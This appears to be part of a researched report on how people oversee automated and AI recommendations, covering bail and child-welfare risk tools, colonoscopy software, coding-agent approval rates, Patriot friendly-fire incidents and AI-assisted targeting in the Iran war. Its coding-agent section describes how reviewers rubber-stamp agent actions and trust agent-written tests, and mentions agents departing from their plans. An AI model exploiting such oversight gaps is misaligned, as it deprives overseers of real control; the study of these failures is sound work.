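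A risk score can also shift when a clinic's patients or equipment differ from those used to calibrate it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, and found that the threshold needed recalibration. Under the MASAI rule, a downward shift in scores would mean that more women had their mammograms read by only one reader, without anyone having decided on that change. Clinics can detect such a shift by tracking the share of examinations that score 10, which should stay near a tenth.

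### Skills after regular use of AI

Some clinical evidence now supports Bainbridge's argument that automation erodes the skills needed to take over. Sánchez's review identifies one study that directly measured how doctors perform without AI after using it routinely. Budzyń and colleagues examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

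In the three months before the centres introduced it, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 such examinations (28.4 per cent), compared with 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study didn't randomly assign anyone to use AI, so patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres may have used the software for different kinds of patient once they had it. The season or some other change at the centres could also have contributed. Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may have become used to its prompts and looked less carefully without them, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Three months is too short to tell whether the effect lasts.

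Colonoscopy software also has clear benefits while it is running. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, it raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points, though the 14-point gain came mostly from small growths. If the detection rate rises by 9 points when doctors use AI and falls by 6 when they work without it, a hospital finds fewer adenomas overall only if more than 60 per cent of its colonoscopies take place without AI. This is only a rough guide because the figures come from different patients, but occasional software failures alone wouldn't cancel the benefit. Detection would fall most among doctors who train with AI at one hospital and then work without it at another.

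A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test all of them without it. Meanwhile, a hospital could schedule some AI-free colonoscopies at random each month and track each doctor's detection rate in them. These colonoscopies would give doctors practice as well as measure their skills, but if the software does find more adenomas, patients examined without it would be more likely to have one missed.

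## Records of what people do with recommendations at work

Most organisations never run a trial of how well their staff review an AI system's recommendations, but they usually log how often staff depart from them. This override rate is easy to calculate, but on its own it is weak evidence of how well staff review. Staff who override 1 per cent of recommendations may be catching every error made by a system that is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, or they may rarely be checking a system that is wrong in 20 per cent. A high rate can result from a poor system or from reviewers who stubbornly reject good recommendations.

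Even with the same system, the same override rate can mean very different things. In a hypothetical example, two offices each handle 1,000 cases with the same model. The model is wrong in 100 cases at each office, and the staff of each office override 100 recommendations.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
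| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 180 |

Both logs show an override rate of 10 per cent, but the staff of office B would do equally well by choosing at random which 100 cases to override.

Telling the offices apart requires knowing which decisions were right, and outcomes often show this for only one of the choices. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so nobody learns whether the detention was necessary. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can get around it if they know the system was wrong in particular cases, or if either the advice or the reviewers were assigned to cases at random.

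People can also override a recommendation because of their values, even when they agree with the system about the facts. A judge may accept that a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of missing court and still think release is worth the risk, just as some pilots accepted a slightly longer route to stay farther from a storm.

### Child protection: wrong scores after a technical fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. It estimates how likely it is that the authorities will remove each child involved from home and that somebody will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool marks the investigation as mandatory, and a worker who wants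 to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so the tool had shown some workers the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to find out whether the workers had noticed. No researcher could ethically have planted such errors in real reports of child abuse. The study covered 11,802 reports, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

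The workers took some account of the tool. They sent about 45 per cent of reports to investigation both before and after it arrived, but they chose different ones. Among reports that should have been marked mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. The table shows what they did when the score was wrong.

| What the worker saw | What the tool should have shown | Share investigated |
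|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | About 30% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| Mandatory mark (all cases) | | 66% |
| Mandatory mark | No mark | 57% |

Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low, but less good at spotting mandatory marks that were wrong. They closed 43 per cent of the wrongly marked cases without an investigation, compared with 34 per cent of all marked cases. Workers evidently overrode the tool even though they needed a supervisor's approval, but more than half of the families it marked by mistake were still investigated.

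Later events support the workers' judgement about the low scores. Among reports with a score of 11 to 15 that a social worker investigated by visiting the family, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for only 15 per cent of the others. There is no such evidence for reports that nobody investigated. Even the corrected score is only a better prediction, so a worker who departs from it may still be right.

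Workers investigated the most serious reports at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They may have noticed that those scores were wrong, or they may have paid little attention to the score after reading the family's records. Either habit protects the child, but the second is weaker evidence that people can detect a faulty score.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to information was a key reason for these results. The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct values. The researchers also stress that the workers had learned the job before the tool existed, which may not be true of the people who replace them. The tool didn't display the data behind its score. Displaying it might have exposed the zeros, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records. The researchers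 couldn't test any of these explanations separately.

It also cites an older study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high because of these errors, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. So people who can correct one kind of error don't necessarily correct its opposite, and a single rate for all the errors they catch can hide the difference.

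### Kentucky: the effect of adding a recommendation

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial, and may require a deposit, called money bail. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Kentucky judges already had such scores in June 2011, when a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scores were still calculated the same way, so researchers can separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the scores.

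Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom nothing was recommended before or after the policy took effect. Decisions not to set money bail rose by 50 per cent for the low- and moderate-risk groups. Part of this increase arose because the policy also required judges to consider the risk scores, which they had apparently done in only about 80 per cent of cases before. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk.

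A recommendation that adds no new information about the defendant shouldn't change a judge's prediction. Albright proposes that it affects decisions by shifting blame. If a judge releases someone on the tool's advice and that person commits a crime, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this account, though court records don't include judges' motives.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They soon went back to their usual decisions, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Someone looking only at the override rate would have thought the judges were using the tool better for a few weeks.

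The Kentucky advice also helped defendants less than the rise in lenient decisions suggests. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms using such tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on how many people were in jail. Lenient decisions can rise without jail numbers falling much, because some defendants spared money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway. Judges also varied greatly in how closely they followed the advice. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier paper by Albright found that the gap in incarceration between black and white defendants grew after the tool's introduction, partly because judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for black defendants, a difference that a statewide override rate would not show.

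### Dane County and Utah: advice given at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly selected the cases in which judges received advice based on the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that calculates risk scores from a defendant's age and criminal history. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The researchers also calculated the recommendation for cases in which the judge didn't see it.

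| Share of cases in which the judge ... | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| released someone despite advice to set cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| set cash bail despite advice to release | 9.4% | 7.4% |

An ordinary log would contain only the right-hand column, in which the judge followed the tool three times out of four. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because the judge agreed with the recommendation 70 per cent of the time even when it was hidden. Seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An organisation can find its own baseline rate of agreement by having staff decide some cases before they see the system's answer.

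Random assignment also solves the problem of missing outcomes. Let *M* be the share of all defendants whom the judge released without cash bail and who then got into trouble, *B* the share who had to pay cash bail, and *r* the unknown share who would have got into trouble if released without it. The judge makes two kinds of mistake: releasing people who get into trouble (*M*), and setting bail for people who would have stayed out of it. The second group is everyone given bail, minus those who really would have got into trouble, or $B - (r - M)$. The total is

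$$\text{share of wrong decisions} = 2M + B - r$$

Nobody can observe *r*, but random assignment made the two groups of defendants alike, so *r* is the same in both, apart from random variation, and cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. The trial can therefore show whether advice changed the number of mistakes, though not how often the judge was wrong.

In a trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in wrong decisions between cases where the judge saw the tool's advice and cases where the judge didn't. They also found no sign that seeing the advice made the judge better at overriding it correctly. They estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. A language model from 2024 or earlier also did worse than the judge, but this is weak evidence about current models.

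The judge had information that the tool lacked. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier paper on the same trial, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes added how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there. This extra information may explain why the judge did better than the tool, but the trial didn't vary what the judge knew. A simpler explanation is that the tool was stricter. It recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge set it in 25 per cent, so the tool had more chances of recommending bail unnecessarily.

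*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties, covering 9,855 cases, with very different results. Utah judges make the first decision from a file, without hearing the defendant or a lawyer. They disagreed with the recommendation in about 58 per cent of cases when they couldn't see it and 52 per cent when they could. These disagreements came overwhelmingly from judges who were harsher than the tool, whereas in Dane County most came from a judge who was more lenient. Each place has its own formula for turning scores into advice, so the recommendations weren't strictly comparable. Still, the 52 per cent override rate reflects local attitudes to bail at least as much as the quality of the tool.

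In the Utah cases where judges had no advice from the tool, some defendants got cash bail although the tool would have recommended release, and 14.0 per cent of them were later rearrested. The rate was 9.8 per cent among defendants whom the judge released and the tool would also have recommended releasing. The judges may have picked out riskier people. But bail itself can change what people do, for instance by making them lose a job, and nobody can be rearrested while in jail, so these raw figures aren't enough to show that the overrides were right.

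### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges' overrides improve on an algorithm's recommendations, using 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18 per cent of the recommendations. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants recommended for release and released 54 per cent of those recommended for detention.

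Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, so that lenient judges would not look careless. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime) there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who accepts the tool's ranking but prefers to release more people would have the same misconduct rate as the tool.

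Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues compared misconduct across judges who released different shares of the defendants below a given score, then extended the trend to estimate misconduct if all of them were released.

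On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides no better than random, as the staff of office B did.

The good and bad judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court could not have used override rates to tell which judges to trust. Years of experience didn't distinguish the two groups either, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

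The difference between the stronger and weaker judges seems to lie in how they used facts that the tool ignored. All the judges received a report with such facts, including a description of the charges, the defendant's housing and any aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which predict more. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the stronger judges attached more to mental health, drug use and money. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that a model given extra facts from these reports became better at predicting the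 stronger judges' decisions and worse at predicting the weaker judges' decisions. That suggests the stronger judges used the facts consistently.

The figures for individual judges are too imprecise to identify most of these good judges reliably, even with an average of about 600 cases each, so a court couldn't safely let only its best judges override the tool. It could more easily tell all its judges which facts predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when setting money bail, but they didn't test this.

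The study assumes that judges have only one legitimate aim, to prevent misconduct while releasing most people, which is the law in this city. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or only missed court dates. The method would be much less suitable for sentencing, where a judge may also consider punishment.

The city's results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judge, because the two studies measured different things. In the Dane County comparison, the tool's stricter standard counted against it, while the city comparison removed any difference in strictness and tested only whether the judges or the tool ranked defendants better. The city's judges also generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a prosecutor. The Dane County judge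 decided at a hearing, where a defence lawyer could add facts. A court therefore can't infer from either result how well judges perform in general.

### Drug alerts and medical guidelines

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may clash with an allergy, another drug or a kidney problem. Doctors dismiss many of these alerts, often rightly. The software may warn about two drugs that a patient has taken together safely for years, or about an "allergy" that was only an upset stomach. In such cases the doctor often knows something that the rule behind the alert doesn't take into account.

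To find out how often overrides are right, a hospital can have pharmacists check a sample of alerts against the patients' records. The sample has to include alerts that doctors accepted, so that the hospital can also work out what share of the important alerts were dismissed. Suppose doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the pharmacists agree with 850 of those decisions. The overrides are then 94 per cent correct. But if only 80 of the 1,000 alerts were important, and doctors overrode 50 of them, they dismissed most of the important alerts. Asking doctors to override less would not help much, because they would still have to pick out the 80 important alerts from 920 irrelevant ones. Removing alerts that doctors almost always dismiss for good reason would make the important ones easier to notice.

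Studies of medical guidelines give some idea of how well doctors judge when to depart from a recommendation. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and others on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors did no better than chance. They also cite a study by Finkelstein and others, which found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. People with expert knowledge might be recognising real exceptions, or they might be overconfident. Neither study concerned an AI system or drug alerts, though both involved doctors deciding whether a general rule fitted a particular patient.

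### Coding agents that ask before they act

Software agents produce override records on a much larger scale. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, was built to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, which puts it at level 5 of the ten-level scale. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. The figure was 93 per cent earlier in the year, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

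The approval rate alone doesn't establish that people have stopped paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", although that explanation is plausible. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 per cent of them are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully has the same approval rate as a user who rejects 3 per cent at random. The rise from 93 per cent could mean that the agent improved, that users became less careful, or that different people were using it. Anthropic also had a reason to present approval as a habit, because it was announcing that a mode with far fewer requests would become the default on several of its plans.

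Before starting a task, the agent can propose a plan. The website Hyrax reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests to carry out a single action, and infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single actions with little attention. The rejected plans at least show that these users are willing to say no. But a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a command that lists files, and users who reject a plan may just be asking for a revision. Developers who have corrected a plan also have less reason to object to the steps that follow from it.

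Supervision changes with experience. JC AI Wiki, a website that summarises a report Anthropic published in February 2026, gives these figures:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act without asking at all | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Rate of interrupting the agent | 5% | About 9% |

The figures for acting without asking compare users with fewer than 50 sessions and users with about 750. People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more, possibly because experienced users stop checking each step in advance and instead watch the work and step in when something looks wrong. Another possible explanation is that interrupting is the only way to stop an agent that no longer asks, so users now interrupt when they would previously have refused permission.

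Neither figure measures whether supervision improved. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as republished by The Greek Courier (2026), notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the shift may come from users changing the settings to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from typical beginners in more than practice, because some of those who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it will have left.

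Users can interrupt the agent only if they are watching it. The median time the agent works without stopping is about 45 seconds, but JC AI Wiki reports that the very longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The developer may be away during stretches that long, so limiting what the agent can reach protects more than the user's ability to stop it.

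To judge the approvals, a company would need to record how many approved actions someone had to undo, how much that cost, and whether each request had contained enough information to show the problem. It could then tell a careless approval from one that any reasonable reviewer would have given.

### People who oversee AI systems as part of their job

Interviews can show how reviewers reach a decision that a log records only as "approved". Mitchell and colleagues summarise a study by Dhanorkar and others of experienced developers who oversee coding agents. The developers took shortcuts by treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed automated tests. They also relied too much on the agent when they worked slightly outside their expertise, for example in an unfamiliar programming language.

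These shortcuts save a lot of time, and tests are often a better check than a tired reader. But the shortcuts fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the fault. If the agent also wrote the tests, the developer has little independent evidence. Some developers became so unfamiliar with the code that they found even simple problems hard to fix, so a fall in rejections could mean that developers have become less able to find reasons to reject the agent's work. The interviews can't show how common this is.

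In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors reviewed the conversations afterwards and could not stop an answer before a student saw it. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

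The workload was manageable, but the tutors found the work repetitive, and one compared it to a chore. They mostly couldn't tell whether it made any difference. They were also unsure what they were meant to achieve, and one realised that the same behaviour had seemed wrong in one chat and right in another. They complained less when they could see a result. One described catching bad behaviour as "a dopamine hit", and several valued the task when they thought it would help future students.

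Their doubts had a basis. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' comments before letting them affect students, so the comments changed the assistant only once, in week 9. This was sensible, but for two months the tutors had no visible influence on the system they were reviewing. If this went on longer in an office, reviewers might stop reporting problems because nothing happened when they did, and the log would then make the system look more reliable.

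In week 9 the researchers also changed the software so that tutors could filter conversations, share interesting ones with each other, and write to a student directly. Tutors liked the filter because it let them choose more stimulating chats. All but one reported a greater sense of mastery afterwards, but the uncertainty about their influence remained.

The filter could weaken the review, though, because if reviewers pick the conversations that interest them, nobody may read a dull one with a serious error, and the share of problems they report no longer represents the system as a whole. An employer could let reviewers choose some of their cases and assign the rest at random. The study is better evidence about why reviewers lose interest than about how much harm follows, since it didn't measure how many errors the tutors caught. It also covered only eight tutors on one course, whose work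 is very different from a caseworker's decisions about benefits.

### Did useful overrides depend on extra information?

| Reviewers | What they knew that the system didn't | Evidence on their overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny call workers | The call, and correct values in the records | They investigated reports with scores that were too low about twice as often as others with similar scores |
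| Dane County judge | The police account, and sometimes the defence's | The judge set less unnecessary bail than the tool would have, partly through being more lenient |
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Charge details, housing and aggravating circumstances | About one judge in ten improved on the tool |
| Users of a coding agent | What they want from the project, and which files matter | Approval rates only, with no record of outcomes |

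Useful overrides appear to require extra information, but extra information is far from enough. The bail judges all had the same kind of report, and most made worse decisions using it. More discretion doesn't help by itself either. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who often overrode a test's recommendations hired worse employees.

The call workers may have done better than most judges because of the kind of information they used. When their tool had a fact wrong, such as a family's history with the child welfare service, they could look up the right one, so they didn't have to be better than the tool at predicting a child's future. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant because of an out-of-state address has the fact right but is guessing what it means, and the tool was better at that kind of prediction than most judges. The two studies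 differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. It also wouldn't cover a case like the Hamburg diversion, where a pilot made a good prediction that Hanover would fill up.

An organisation can test the idea with its own records if reviewers note the fact behind each override. Someone can later check whether the fact was true, whether the system already had it, and whether it was connected with the outcome. If the city's judges had kept such notes, they would have repeatedly written "lives out of state" for defendants who were no more likely than others to miss court.

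## Military cases: air defence and AI-assisted targeting

The call workers in Allegheny County could open a family's records before overriding a score. A soldier operating an air defence missile may have only a minute to decide, with little to go on besides a symbol on a radar screen. Officers planning an air campaign may have longer for each target, unless the campaign involves hundreds of strikes a day. In both jobs, software labels an object as hostile or proposes it as a target, a person decides whether to fire, and a wrong decision can't be reversed.

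### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, and its computer classifies the objects its radar tracks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriots destroyed two aircraft from their own side and killed three people.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry's findings on the first case. Late on March 22, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and its symbol on the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had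 about one minute to decide, and they launched a missile that killed both airmen.

The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working without direct links to its battalion headquarters, not that the computer fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The computer supplied the label and the crew launched the missile, which is close to level 5 on the ten-level scale. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

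The label was wrong because the criteria behind it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The aircraft's IFF equipment also had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit didn't show. The battery crew's IFF query couldn't reveal the mistake, because the computer already used a missing IFF reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but it didn't have the codes. If a power failure had disabled the whole IFF unit, the codes might not have helped.

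In the second case, a Patriot's computer misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both cases. Its full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't give the engagement mode or the decision time for the F/A-18.

### What a veto window demands of a crew

The Tornado's crew died even though a person had to launch the Patriot missile. With a veto window, the missile launches unless someone stops it in time. The soldiers would have had the same minute to find a reason not to fire, and the airmen would also have died if the soldiers had done nothing. The inquiry's findings show that the soldiers had little to help them decide.

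| To stop a wrong shot within a minute, a crew needs | What the Patriot crew had |
|---|---|
| a reason to doubt the label | Training on generic threats, with little on false alarms |
| information the computer hasn't already used | A radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and no wider picture of the airspace |
| permission to wait | A doctrine of reacting quickly and engaging early |

The last row may have mattered most. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so the crew could have avoided the mistake by waiting. But if the label had been right, waiting could have killed them. Suppose a real missile would kill eight soldiers and a mistaken shot would kill two airmen. Firing would then result in fewer deaths on average if the label had more than a 20 per cent chance of being right, but the crew had no way to estimate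 that chance.

It was lower than their training implied. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and the other two were against the friendly aircraft, so none was against a real anti-radiation missile.

According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and the Army trained operators to trust the software, which made false alarms dangerous. That much trust suits a heavy missile attack, but it could be reckless when missiles are rare. In Iraq, nine missiles appeared among about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile (an invented rate), it would raise about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. With 900 enemy missiles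 and the same number of flights, fewer than 1 in 200 alarms would be false.

Hawley, who studied the incidents for the Army Research Laboratory, mostly blames decisions made long before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training didn't reflect this. Crews had also gradually gone from running the system to supervising it, while their training still consisted largely of drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. This resembles the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, though the briefing attributes it to the choice of training rather than to automation.

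Both the RAF inquiry and the Defense Science Board recommended changes to equipment and procedures. The RAF inquiry called for research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and for closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry also recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board called for better IFF, shared data between air defence systems, safe corridors for returning aircraft and more operator control over Patriot's major actions. Hawley quotes the board as also recommending that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

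More operator control alone would not have been enough, because the crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the launch. Practice with false alarms would have given them a reason to hesitate, and a data link might have given them something to check. Fixing the IFF would have made both unnecessary. But a crew that learns to hesitate may lose its battery to a real missile. The board expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks, which would make it harder to judge when to hesitate.

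### What the Maven Smart System supplied in the Iran war

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American commanders planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed from a 2010s Pentagon project for analysing drone video. Anthropic's language model Claude was only one part of Maven, according to Defense One (2026), though some early reports treated Claude as the targeting system.

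The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarises a talk about Maven by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions to use. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) adds that Maven's algorithms pick out potential targets from the data, while Claude helps planners sort the information and set priorities.

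In terms of the four functions that designers can automate separately, Maven gathered and analysed data and proposed what to do, while people kept the decision to strike. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* describes a demonstration in which Stanley moved potential targets into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff had previously needed eight or nine separate systems to do this. Commanders remain legally responsible for each strike, and military lawyers advise them. None of these accounts gives the number of people who examined each target or describes what they checked.

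Georgia Tech's article cites a report of 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours. According to Lyngaas, Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran Central Command during the 2025 bombing of Iran, said the command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets a day. War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 targets to get roughly 86 seconds for each decision.

That figure is the average gap between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Fifty teams working in parallel would each have 72 minutes per target, and planners can prepare many targets months before a war. A fairer use of the number is to estimate the staff time proper checks would take. If one check takes an hour, 1,000 targets a day need 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The public doesn't know whether Central Command had that many reviewers.

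There is also no recent public figure for how often Maven is wrong. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. Those numbers are too old to describe the system used in Iran, and they measure only how well objects are recognised in images, which is one step in choosing a target.

Reviewers of targets also face a different kind of error from the pilots approaching Hamburg. The diversion tool's main fault was not marking a good option. Leaving out a valid target may make an attack less effective, but including a school may kill children. The reviewer's most important job is therefore to find any entry that doesn't belong on the list.

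### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while children were in class. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound and had once been part of that compound.

The US at first denied striking the area, but WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation pointed to American responsibility. A UN fact-finding mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the attack. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the investigators said the US had failed to update its targeting data and to confirm that the building was a military objective. They called the attack indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission isn't a court, and its standard of proof is lower than a criminal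 trial's. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the report, and the Pentagon said its investigation was continuing.

The death toll is still disputed. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) cited a reported 168. Lyngaas cites Iranian state media as saying that at least 168 children died. Later counts are lower. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes the total of 156 to Minab's prosecutor and reports that the UN mission counted 157, including 123 children.

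Press reports on the US investigation describe a data failure. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.

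Better information was available. The UN mission found that the school had operated since 2016, was walled off from the compound, and had publicly visible murals, signs and a playground. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from December 2025 that shows the walled-off school with people in front of it. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Checking a current image might have stopped the strike, but a second approval based on the same file would have added little, as with the caseworker and the out-of-date income record.

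Evidence on whether AI contributed to the Iran school strike is thin and has changed. According to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told the New York Times in March that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike. Semafor's sources also blamed people, and Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article carried by The Straits Times, reported that Pentagon investigators had found that "over-reliance on artificial intelligence" contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery.

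That report is serious, but the finding it describes is unpublished. The article doesn't identify the AI system, explain what staff relied on it for, or say whether a person would have caught the error without it. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that software selected the school or failed to flag it. The March and October reports don't necessarily conflict, because people can make the decisive mistake and still have relied too much on a machine.

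Better software might have helped. The Straits Times article *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets* mentions a proposal to automatically compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The school had been open for ten years, so this check could have run long before the war. It would not have depended on anyone being alert during the attack.

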